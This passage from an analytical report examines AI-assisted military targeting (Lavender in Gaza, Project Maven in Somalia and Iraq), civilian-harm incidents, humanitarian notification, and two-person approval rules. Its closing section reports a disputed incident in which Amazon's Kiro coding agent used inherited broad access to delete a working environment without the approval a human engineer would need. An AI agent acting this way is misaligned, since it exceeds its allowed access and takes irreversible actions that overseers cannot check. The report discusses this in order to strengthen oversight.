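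Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible, Bloomberg's sources said. According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and these also pointed to US responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage that normally follows, in which analysts, usually at the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

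A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be independent of Central Command and other agencies with a role in the strike. This argument has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had reportedly supplied the outdated data, and its analysts would have been reviewing the results of their own agency's mistake. But one of Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have taken place at the same time, which would have let investigators compare them.

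The investigation's independence was limited too. A general from outside Central Command led it but submitted the report in April to Central Command, which kept it. The US official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years, while other sources saw it as damage control. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. An analyst who remembered this would have had good reason to hesitate before writing frankly about the school strike.

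In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the US elections at the earliest. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also includes a provision to compel its release. Neither provision would help much while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.

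The separate investigation included interviews with service members involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see what they had said, according to Cohen's sources. This secrecy was a more immediate problem than the delay in assigning blame, because commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used the information to avoid repeating the mistake.

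## What AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Somalia shows

The Minab school was a single target, so it can't show how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation. The longer campaigns in Gaza and Somalia provide more cases. Israeli officers have described how they reviewed thousands of names that software flagged in Gaza, and a monitoring group has compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's models were introduced there. Neither military has said how many recommendations its reviewers rejected, so outsiders must rely on interviews and casualty counts.

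### Twenty seconds a name

The public account of the review in Gaza comes mostly from +972 Magazine's *Lavender*, an April 2024 report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he names only by initials. They said the Lavender system scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage, they said, it had marked as many as 37,000 people, including low-ranking suspects, and their homes for possible strikes.

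Two other systems worked alongside Lavender. According to The Conversation's summary of the reporting, Where's Daddy tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings as targets, and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" because it produced targets so quickly.

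About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 percent belonged to one of the groups. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence behind each name. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure that it was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

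At that rate, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Giving each name half an hour would have taken 77 analysts a month. That is a lot of trained people to find at the start of a war, but a large intelligence service could do it.

### What Israel disputes

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender a database and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The Guardian's story about Lavender doesn't count as a second source because +972 had shared its interviews with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

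The IDF and the officers contradict each other about the scores, but they may not contradict each other about the review. The IDF described what analysts are required to do, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts would be true if officers ignored the rules in the first weeks of the war, the period they mostly discussed. +972 Magazine reports that in practice the officers treated the machine's output as if it were a human decision.

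In December 2024 the Washington Post's own investigation, *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*, reported that senior officers had argued about the quality of AI-assisted intelligence and whether anyone was scrutinising the recommendations enough. An internal audit had found that some language tools misunderstood Arabic slang. The IDF replied that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The Post's account makes it more believable that the review was cursory, but doesn't confirm the 20-second or 90 percent figures.

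Nobody disputes that Lavender exists and that analysts used it, but outsiders cannot determine whether it scored people, how many officers reviewed names as quickly as Abraham's sources did, or how the army conducted its sampling.

### What the 90 percent covers

Even if the army drew its sample perfectly, the sample could give only an estimate of the error rate. If 30 of 300 sampled names were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 14 percent. On a list of 37,000, that would mean between about 2,600 and 5,200 people wrongly marked, with 3,700 as the best estimate.

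The estimate also applies only to the list the sample came from. A commander who later lowered the cut-off score to get more names would add the most doubtful cases, which would raise the error rate.

The 90 percent figure is an average across the list. Suppose 20,000 people had very high scores and 4 percent of them were civilians, while the other 17,000 scored just above the cut-off and 17 percent of them were civilians. The whole list would still be 90 percent right, but about one in six names in the lower group would be a mistake. An army that knew this could focus its analysts' time on that group.

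People checking the sampled names would have missed some of Lavender's mistakes if they used the same phone records as the software. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender wrongly marked civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Rechecking the phone's history would not reveal that it had a new owner.

The sample measured whether each person named belonged to an armed group and did not account for anyone else in the house. If Where's Daddy sent an alert when a correctly identified fighter came home, and the strike killed his children too, his name would still count as correct in the sample.

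Most importantly, the figure describes the list before anyone reviewed it. To measure what the review added, the army would have to take a second sample from the names officers approved and compare the two error rates. It has published no such comparison. If the officers' description is accurate, there is little reason to expect that the review lowered the error rate much. For example, if 300 of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, removing them would lower the rate from 10 percent to about 9.3 percent.

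### Somalia before and after Maven

US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia received Maven's first models in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compares alleged US strikes in the two years up to that month with those in the following two years. Its main finding, also published by its partner The Intercept in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is that civilian deaths rose. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

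| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from strikes becoming deadlier for civilians.

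The evidence that strikes became more harmful is weaker than it looks, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 about one time in four.

The rules also changed shortly before the software arrived. By April 2017 the Trump administration had declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities", so commanders no longer had to clear strikes with the White House. According to The Intercept, this also loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to Informed Comment (2018), General Thomas Waldhauser, who ran US operations in Africa, said at the time that he would keep the near-certainty standard for civilians. The Intercept also reports that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes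 and that the military used more private contractors.

The timing suggests that the rules mattered more than the software. Informed Comment reports 32 US strikes in Somalia in 2017, all but two from July onwards. At that pace, about five a month, the US would have carried out some 120 strikes over the next two years even without Maven. In Yemen, where the administration made the same declaration, 30 strikes followed within a month of the news, before Maven was in use in the field anywhere.

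Operators may also have made little use of Maven at first. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) reviews *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, which is also Shabibi's source for when the models arrived. Manson found that the operators in Somalia thought the software useless and disconnected it, though a contractor later helped them get some use from it. The "after" period therefore includes an unknown number of strikes in which AI played no part.

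The Intercept accepts that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish how much AI contributed. It also argues that there is no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or less harmful. That is right, but the same data couldn't have shown a benefit, because looser rules might have hidden one. In reply to questions, Palantir said that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

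### Whose count

In early 2020, US Africa Command said that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2020). It has since accepted others that it first denied. The command accepts a death only if it finds that a US strike was more likely than not responsible. It rejected reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths near the town of Jamaame without saying whether it had interviewed relatives or hospital staff, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*.

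Airwars has a lower threshold, and its totals depend on how it attributes strikes. The study's two periods add up to at least 104 civilian deaths in four years, but an archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only strikes that the US declared or probably carried out. The newer total of 104 must include less certain strikes or new information. This affects the comparison between the two periods if monitors found it easier to collect reports in the later one.

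The woman and child in Africa Command's count were a 22-year-old and her four-year-old daughter, killed in a strike near El Buur on April 1, 2018, four months after Maven reached Somalia. Journalists obtained a military review of the strike through a freedom of information request. According to 1619 Education's description of the review, the analysts felt pressure to strike as quickly as possible, and the attack went ahead even though they disagreed about who was in the target vehicle and how many people it carried.

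Whether Maven was running that day is not public. Either way, the reviewers had noticed some uncertainty, and the attack went ahead. Making analysts more alert would not have prevented those deaths without a rule that such a disagreement halts the strike until someone resolves it.

### Seeing a vehicle and knowing who is in it

In 2019 Maven supported the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American cameras were pointing at his compound. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. One of the men in the vehicle, a farm worker called Barakat, told NPR, the US public radio network, that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected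 his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly reported a vehicle, so its output would not be counted as an error in a test of its accuracy. The commander, who had only minutes to decide while a raid was in progress, misjudged what the vehicle was doing there. A reviewer who checked the detection against the same video would only have confirmed that there was a vehicle.

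The same ability can protect people. *Project Maven* also describes a drone crew that was about to fire when an analyst noticed that a shepherd had walked into view. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that the analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, while Maven found him in under a second when staff later ran it on the same video. This is one anecdote from people who built the system, but the benefit is plausible, and it would be largest where software looks for civilians as well as targets.

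### Published accuracy figures

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. People still quote those figures, but the Pentagon has since had more than two years to replace the models they describe. Manson's book and the articles about it contain figures published later, but most of them concern even older models.

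| Where | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong |
| Afghanistan | About 70 percent success |
| Philippines, with models that had reached 70 percent in Afghanistan | About 30 percent success |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten false detections per square kilometre |

The first row comes from Kraus and the others from *Point, click, destroy*. In the Philippines, people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty Afghan ground. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts like western Iraq's. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published an accuracy figure for the version that US forces used against Iran in 2026. That version may be far more accurate, but the older results suggest that a single figure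 would still be little help to a commander in predicting its accuracy in a new country.

The figures also measure different things. A model with 60 percent accuracy might be missing tanks, which lets some of the enemy escape, or calling tractors tanks, which endangers farmers. At ten false detections per square kilometre, a town of 20 square kilometres would have 200 of them. If the model also found 15 real vehicles there, 93 percent of its detections would be wrong. Comparing 60 with 84 percent does not show how often an analyst is right after seeing Maven's answer, which is the number a commander most needs.

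### Recommendations that nobody acted on

Observers without access to the systems can count strikes and, with effort, identify the dead. Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior technology official at US Central Command had said publicly that Maven helped find targets for that night's attack, which hit more than 85 sites. Central Command first told Airwars there was no indication that AI was used in targeting the strike that killed al-Rawi. It later said it could not tell whether AI had been used, a response Hehir also cites.

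Airwars has read many American military assessments of civilian harm, including more than 1,000 that the New York Times obtained in 2022, and found that they did not examine the technology used in choosing targets.

Even a complete list of AI-assisted strikes would not show how well the reviewers had worked, because it would leave out the recommendations they rejected. Suppose outsiders find ten strikes in which software had picked the wrong building. The reviewers may have rejected another 90 wrong buildings, and so caught 90 percent of the errors, or they may have rejected none. The accounts from Gaza are therefore valuable, even though they are anonymous, because the officers could describe the names they approved and how little they did before approving them.

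The missing records would not be hard to keep. According to Airwars, the head of the US agency that runs much of Maven said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If that label had stayed with each target into the strike file, Central Command could have told al-Rawi's family whether software had helped choose the car he was standing beside.

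## Consulting the people an action would affect

An army can learn a lot about civilians from people who are not its targets, and it can ask many of them before it has a target. It can't always consult the targets themselves. When US forces attacked the vehicle near Barisha in 2019, the commander could hardly have asked the men inside where they were going, and a fighter who hears that an army is asking about him will leave.

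Consultation on one action concerns a particular attack, as when an army asks an ally to agree to it or tells residents to leave a building. In standing consultation, the army asks in advance about the rules, data and lists it will use for every attack, such as where the clinics are, which tracks the aid lorries take and what people carry at harvest time. In spring, someone in the town with the sheds could explain the fruit trade without learning of any bombing the army planned for autumn.

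### Getting onto the no-strike list

Aid organisations already take part in standing consultation through humanitarian notification. According to the Norwegian Refugee Council, an organisation sends the UN the coordinates and a description of a building or journey, usually through its humanitarian office, OCHA, which then informs the armed forces. OCHA (2015) set out a voluntary system of this kind for the coalition fighting in Iraq and Syria, which had accepted notifications of fixed sites since September 2014 and then began to accept notifications of journeys too. The UN Security Council promoted the practice after a 2016 resolution on protecting medical care in war, according to *Deconfliction* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

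Aid workers can look like fighters in sensor data. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that they often travel in convoys of armoured vehicles, keep supplies in secure compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. Their employer knows who they are, so notification can prevent an error that a better camera might not.

*Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (The Global Observatory, 2019) reports that a UN team in Yemen passed such information to the Saudi-led coalition, which added permanent sites to a no-strike list once it had accepted them. A list built this way could expose a stale entry like the one for the sheds, but the attacker decides what to accept. GISF, a network concerned with aid workers' security, warns that an armed force could withhold its acknowledgement to control where aid groups work. Its interviewees also described systems that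 sent armies the wrong coordinates. An error of 0.001 degrees in latitude shifts a clinic's listed position by about 110 metres, which could protect another building instead of the clinic.

A fruit cooperative or a village school is unlikely to register with OCHA. OCHA's *Civil-Military Coordination & Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)* reminds the armies in Ukraine that the law protects such places even if they haven't registered. *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (2022), from the American research centre CNA, proposes going beyond the "historically narrow" no-strike list. An army can also list places that never registered, such as the Minab school. Foreign Policy In Focus notes that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

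### The hospital in Kunduz

In late September 2015 the Taliban seized the Afghan city of Kunduz, where Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital. MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several US and Afghan headquarters, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). The hospital had been in the US no-strike database for almost a year, but early on October 3 a US AC-130 gunship destroyed its main building.

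The crew had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops on the ground and missed their briefing. General Joseph Votel later said that in the rush nobody had loaded the no-strike list onto the aircraft, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016). One of the communications systems failed in flight, and avoiding a threat from the ground made the crew's sensors less accurate.

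An Afghan unit was about to clear a government compound under Taliban control, and American troops passed the coordinates to the aircrew. The coordinates seemed to mark an empty field, so the crew looked around and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the right place. The American controller on the ground asked his commander, who asked the Afghans, and within about 15 seconds the crew was told that it was. The Americans on the ground could not see the building, and the crew had not sent them the coordinates of what they were watching, so the Afghans had confirmed a different compound from the one on the crew's screen.

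When the aircraft later moved back over the city, a crew member re-entered the coordinates and found a different compound, which was the real target. The crew asked for a description and were told of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. This also roughly fitted the hospital, and they went back to it. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had MSF's coordinates and the no-strike list but did not realise that the target matched, according to General John Campbell's account in The Washington Times (2015).

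The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF began calling American officials 11 minutes into the attack, and the firing stopped 19 minutes later. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, while MSF counts 42, including 14 of its staff.

MSF had supplied its coordinates, but nobody had connected the list of protected places to the aircraft's sights. A computer can compare a target's coordinates with such a list in well under a second, so a command could require this check before every attack and have a person resolve any match.

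Kunduz also shows the risk of relying on an ally's agreement. An ally or host government with a right to refuse can catch errors that sensors miss, because it may know which ministry runs a building or where its own people are. But in Kunduz the force consulted was the one that wanted the compound cleared, so it had a strong reason to agree. A right to refuse would work better if it were held by someone outside that force, such as a local health official, who could see the same picture and coordinates as the crew. Some governments would gladly approve a strike on a district that opposes them, so their consent can't replace the attacker's own verification. In Minab the host government was the enemy, so the US could not have asked for its consent.

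### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, a food charity, soon after they escorted a delivery to a warehouse in Gaza. The charity had given an Israeli liaison office details of its planned route and vehicles, along with photographs of its staff. Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin, whom Australia appointed to examine Israel's response, traces what happened to this information in the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024).

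The liaison office translated them and sent them to the army's Southern Command. The main order for the operation dealt mostly with the jetty where the food came ashore. The convoy's movements were in an annex sent separately some hours later, and the details never reached the brigade or the drone operator. The army's first inquiry also faulted officers for not reading messages saying that the aid workers would leave in cars, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF dismisses 2 officers over deadly drone strikes on aid workers* (2024).

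During the journey a local guard on one of the trucks fired into the air, and the brigade concluded that Hamas was hijacking the aid. Brigade staff asked the liaison office about the armed men. The office could not reach the convoy, so it contacted the charity's headquarters in the United States, which eventually got a WhatsApp reply from a worker at the warehouse saying that the guards had "fake guns". The exchange seems to have continued after the missiles hit. Binskin thinks a direct line to the aid workers would probably have cleared up the confusion in time. The cars had the charity's logos on their roofs, but the drone operators could not see them at night.

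Commanders had refused a request to strike at the warehouse, and the division commander had ruled out further strikes around aid convoys that night. Brigade staff decided that this restriction no longer applied once the cars drove off. Drones hit three cars within four minutes, as survivors moved from one car to the next.

In August 2026 the army closed the case without a criminal investigation. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) attributes the mistake partly to armed guards whom the charity had not reported and to the cars leaving the agreed route. Binskin had found that the decision to strike came before the cars left that route. The charity called the army's account untrue and asked for an independent investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

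The missing annex may not fully explain the strikes. The Irish Examiner's *‘Guilt by association’*, which carries a Guardian investigation, quotes Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who ordered them. He said the aid workers became targets by mixing with supposed militants, which could mean "near them, talking, playing, hanging out". An officer who took part in the army's inquiry disagreed that one armed man could incriminate 20 people. If Mendel's account of his reasoning is accurate, he might have ordered the strikes even after reading the annex. Notification can correct mistaken identity, but it can't change a rule that makes people targets for standing near a gunman. Standing consultation could address such a rule, because people who had delivered food in Gaza could have told the army how hard it was to stay away from armed men.

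The IDF announcement also covers two incidents in which MSF lost two people each. The army says ricochets from warning shots may have caused the convoy deaths. MSF's *Statement on Israeli Military’s decision to deny a criminal investigation* (2026) describes multiple attacks on that convoy and condemns the closing of both cases. According to the armies' accounts, information was lost at much the same point each time.

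| Incident | Who had the information | Who lacked it or did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Several headquarters | The aircrew, and staff at Bagram who did not compare the coordinates |
| MSF convoy, Gaza City, 2023 | Officers who approved the journey | Troops at the checkpoint, who had not heard of the final approval |
| MSF building, Khan Younis, 2024 | The army, in its newer data | Troops who fired at a window |
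| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | The liaison office and Southern Command | The brigade and the drone operator |

Registering more sites would not have closed these gaps. Binskin suggests reliable real-time contact, markers visible at night and live positions for aid vehicles. Aid groups would have to trust the army a great deal to share live positions, because a force that wanted to attack them could use the same data.

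### Water jugs in Kabul

On August 29, 2021, US forces watched a white Toyota from the air for about eight hours before killing its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family in a drone strike. Ahmadi worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US-based aid organisation, according to the ACLU. The military mistook the jugs of water he was loading into the car for explosives.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the official review, thought it was reasonable to suspect the car at first because intelligence linked it to particular places. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told reporters that no intelligence from the ground was available and that confirmation bias then developed. The video correctly showed a man loading containers but could not show that he was an aid worker or what the containers held.

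His colleagues could have explained his routine, but the strike team was following a car and may not have known whom to call. A register of the vehicles aid organisations used could have helped, as could someone who knew Kabul and watched the video before hearing what the team suspected.

According to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, Said recommended a "red team", a person in the room who would point out that the activity "could also be very benign". That would have been an improvement, but a sceptic from another country can only say that there may be an innocent explanation, while somebody from the city may know what the explanation is. An army could recruit former residents who live far from the fighting and show them suspicious clips mixed with ordinary ones, so that they would not learn which car the army was following.

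Such reviewers could also correct the software's data. Geairon (2026) notes in *Deciding under algorithms* that datasets often miss improvised repairs and the informal routes that aid takes in wartime. For example, a lorry that leaves the main road after dark looks evasive to anyone who doesn't know that aid now travels that way.

Said called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing wider conclusions. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the strike raises questions about the whole programme's methods, which seems right. Haste may explain why nobody got a second opinion, but analysts with more time would still have had only the video.

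### Warning people before an attack

Article 57(2)(c) of Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The warning is meant to let people leave, but it can also reveal a mistaken target if someone monitors the response. If the army told everyone to leave the sheds by noon, a drone might see fruit pickers come out with their baskets, or the cooperative might call to protest. The warning would need to include a telephone number, and the person who answered would need the authority to stop the attack.

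If the building really were a depot, soldiers would use the same hours to drive their trucks away, but the building and anything too heavy to move would remain. Warnings therefore suit strikes on buildings much better than strikes on launchers or individual fighters.

Notices telling civilians where to go can also endanger people who don't follow them. In January 2024 Israeli troops fired at a car carrying the Hamada family in Gaza City. The IDF says the car was approaching the troops and not following a notice it had published for residents. Hind Rajab, a child, survived the first shots and spoke to rescuers by telephone, but she died, and so did two paramedics in the ambulance sent for her. The army has opened a criminal investigation, citing alleged failures in coordinating the ambulance's journey. Some civilians never receive a notice or can't obey it, so moving the wrong way is weak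 evidence that someone is a fighter, and the law still protects civilians who stay.

### Testing software on protective emblems

Aid workers and medics also identify themselves with emblems. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in 2026, argues that the red cross, red crescent, red crystal and aid groups' logos appear to be missing from the data armies use to train targeting software. The Pentagon does not specifically require its algorithms to recognise aid workers. The article proposes pass/fail tests that software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protective emblem was present. Before using a system in a new region, commanders would also have to certify that it had passed tests on the local aid organisations and civilian conditions.

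This requirement is modest and sensible, and testers could measure compliance with enough test pictures. A system that makes no mistakes on 60 pictures could still plausibly miss one emblem in 20. It would take about 300 pictures without a mistake to lower that plausible miss rate to one in 100. The pictures should include emblems at night, covered in dust and seen from the side.

Such a test might have saved few of the people described in this section. The Kunduz crew could not readily see an emblem in the dark, and the drone operators could not see the logos on the charity's cars. The MSF building in Khan Younis had a sign on the front, but the troops were behind the building. The test could also do harm if analysts came to treat a missing emblem as evidence that a site was military. The article calls emblem recognition a first step.

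The article also suggests that software may have flagged Ahmadi's car for matching a pattern learned from car bombs. It offers no direct evidence for this and acknowledges that outsiders cannot know whether it happened.

### Survivors, and a rule for stopping

Survivors can report that a strike hit the wrong place even when the damage assessment records a success. The US military first called the Kabul attack a "righteous strike" and admitted its mistake 19 days later, after investigations by the New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN. Gnych and Purkiss (2021), writing for Airwars, called for a review of hundreds of other cases, most of which had not happened in a capital city with the world's press watching.

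A survivor's report can't help those already killed, but it can protect their neighbours if the army corrects the database entry and looks for others with the same fault. People need somewhere to send reports, and the army should reply to explain what it did with them. Some reports will be false, so staff should check them against pictures and other witnesses' accounts, as they would any source.

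In Foreign Policy In Focus, Hudson proposes going further with a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to stop using the targeting system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. It would also have to explain the system's role publicly. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the problem.

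After Minab, suspending Maven alone would not have corrected the outdated entry. A better rule would also suspend the use of old entries until someone had rechecked the sites. A suspension could also last too long, since inquiries like the one into Minab can take many months. But this could be an argument for the rule, because a command that wanted its software back would have a reason to finish the inquiry. An enemy might stage evidence to trigger a suspension, so someone outside the command would have to judge whether the evidence was credible. The rule also requires a record of which strikes involved AI.

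### Secrecy, lies, speed and who speaks for a town

The need for secrecy is a serious obstacle mainly when the army consults people about a single action. An officer who asks a shopkeeper about some sheds reveals to the town that the army is interested in them. If the army asks about 50 buildings and plans to attack one, the enemy learns very little, and even less if the questions come months before the attack.

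An enemy can register an arms depot as a clinic. Suppose 20 of 1,000 registered sites are really depots. Ignoring the list would endanger the other 980 sites, but never questioning it would shelter the 20 depots. An army can avoid both errors by treating each entry as a claim to check. A match should stop an attack until someone has examined the site, and if the clinic is found to hold rockets, its protection ends under the usual rules. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* takes a similar position on emblems, that an enemy's misuse of them is a crime but does not release the attacker from its duties.

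Lack of time is a good reason not to consult people when a launcher is about to fire, but it hardly applies to the attacks in Kunduz, Gaza and Kabul. In Gaza, the drone operators tracked the charity's vehicles for about half an hour, and the crews in the other two cases had even longer. They lacked a no-strike list on the aircraft or a telephone number that somebody would answer.

Deciding who may speak for the people at risk is harder. A mayor may belong to the armed group, an aid organisation may know only its own clinics, and a neighbour may have a grudge. Like witnesses in court, they do not need to represent anyone to say what a building is used for. Because they may be wrong or lying, an army could pause an attack on one person's word but require other evidence before starting one. It must also protect the people it asks, since the other side may treat them as spies.

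Facts cannot settle how much risk civilians should bear, and no one can accept that risk on behalf of their neighbours. An army can still show its rules to local doctors, teachers and aid workers and ask where the rules would go wrong. For example, a doctor could point out that a rule treating everyone near a gunman as a militant would cover most of her patients. This consultation would not amount to the town's consent, and it would not satisfy those who think ranking people for attack is an affront to dignity.

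## Which military verification methods carry over to software

Even if a neighbour knows what is in the sheds, someone in the army still has to compare that knowledge with the software's recommendation and have the authority to act on a mismatch. Armed forces have strict checking methods for their most dangerous weapons, and software companies use similar ones for changes they cannot undo. These methods were designed for people following checklists and for programs that engineers wrote line by line. A model that learned to label trucks from thousands of pictures lacks things that some of these methods depend on.

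### Two people for one act

Officers launching a missile from an American silo have to turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time (The President and the Bomb, *Two-man rule*). The same principle applies to maintenance and transport. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020) normally requires at least two authorised people to be present wherever somebody could tamper with a nuclear weapon or one of its critical parts.

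Each member of a two-person team must hold a reliability certification, know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Anyone who sees a wrong act must immediately try to stop it. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance can't count as the second person for someone inside. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone person could not perform an unauthorised act, while the current instruction has the more modest stated aim of minimising and detecting the opportunities for one.

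The duty to stop a wrong act would carry over well to targeting. Before the 2018 strike near El Buur in Somalia, analysts disagreed about who was in the vehicle, but the attack went ahead. If any one of them had been able to halt it, it would not have. The competence requirement carries over too, since a second analyst who can't tell a refrigerated lorry from an army truck can't check the first analyst's identification.

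However, the rule depends on both people knowing what the right act looks like. A technician's partner can follow the same checklist and notice a skipped step. Two analysts have no checklist that tells them what is in the sheds tonight, so they can follow every instruction and still agree on a wrong label. The rule protects against one person's malice or carelessness but does little about a false belief that both people share.

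The rule's treatment of emergencies is worth copying. A team may depart from the rule when people or the weapon's security are under immediate threat, but it must report the departure to the base's weapons safety office. A war exercise does not count as an emergency. US units fighting the Islamic State often skipped the targeting process by invoking self-defence. Reporting each case to an outside office would have given someone a reason to ask why the exception had become normal.

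### Approving what a machine wants to do

Computer administrators also use two-person approval for changes that are hard to reverse. The US standards agency NIST lists it among its controls for destroying backups. *Multi-party Approval*, from the data company Snowflake, presents the company's version as a defence against ransomware, because a thief who has stolen one administrator's account can't use it alone to lock everyone out.

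NIST's guidance on changes to computer systems, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, asks for two people with the skill to determine whether a change correctly implements an approved one. They can compare the change with what was approved, whereas a target reviewer has no such reference. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, another copy of the guidance, suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when a situation needs an immediate response, the same problem as with the missile launcher.

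Companies now apply this to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone, tells an operator about medium-risk ones while carrying them out, and needs explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. An automatic filter first removes proposals that break a known rule, so people mainly see the ambiguous ones. If no reviewer is available, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back on a safe default. Leaving the sheds alone is a safe default, but there isn't one for a launcher about to fire.

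Lecture slides from UT Austin add a precaution that would suit targeting well. The agent prepares an exact proposal, and the person approves a digest of it, a short code that changes if anything in the proposal changes. Just before acting, the software checks that the proposal and the data behind it have not changed. In Kunduz in 2015, Afghan troops confirmed one compound while the aircrew was looking at another. If the troops' approval had applied only to a specific set of coordinates, and the aircraft's computer had compared these with the coordinates in its sights, the mismatch would have appeared before the crew fired. But a digest can only reveal changes in the record, so it would stay the same if the army moved out of the sheds and nobody updated the database.

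A dispute about an Amazon outage shows how an AI agent can bypass a two-person rule. In December 2025, one of the company's cloud services failed in one region. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which inherited the engineer's broad access and decided to delete and rebuild a working environment. A human engineer would typically have needed a colleague's approval, but the agent's action did not trigger that requirement. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same problem could have happened with any tool or by hand. As TechTarget notes, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent had deleted the environment.

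Both accounts agree that the access was too broad. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems but, as The Stack points out, did not specify who counts as a peer. The safest way for an army to avoid the same gap is to require a check on the action itself. Any target on a strike list would need a second approval, regardless of whether an analyst or a program added it and which account was used.

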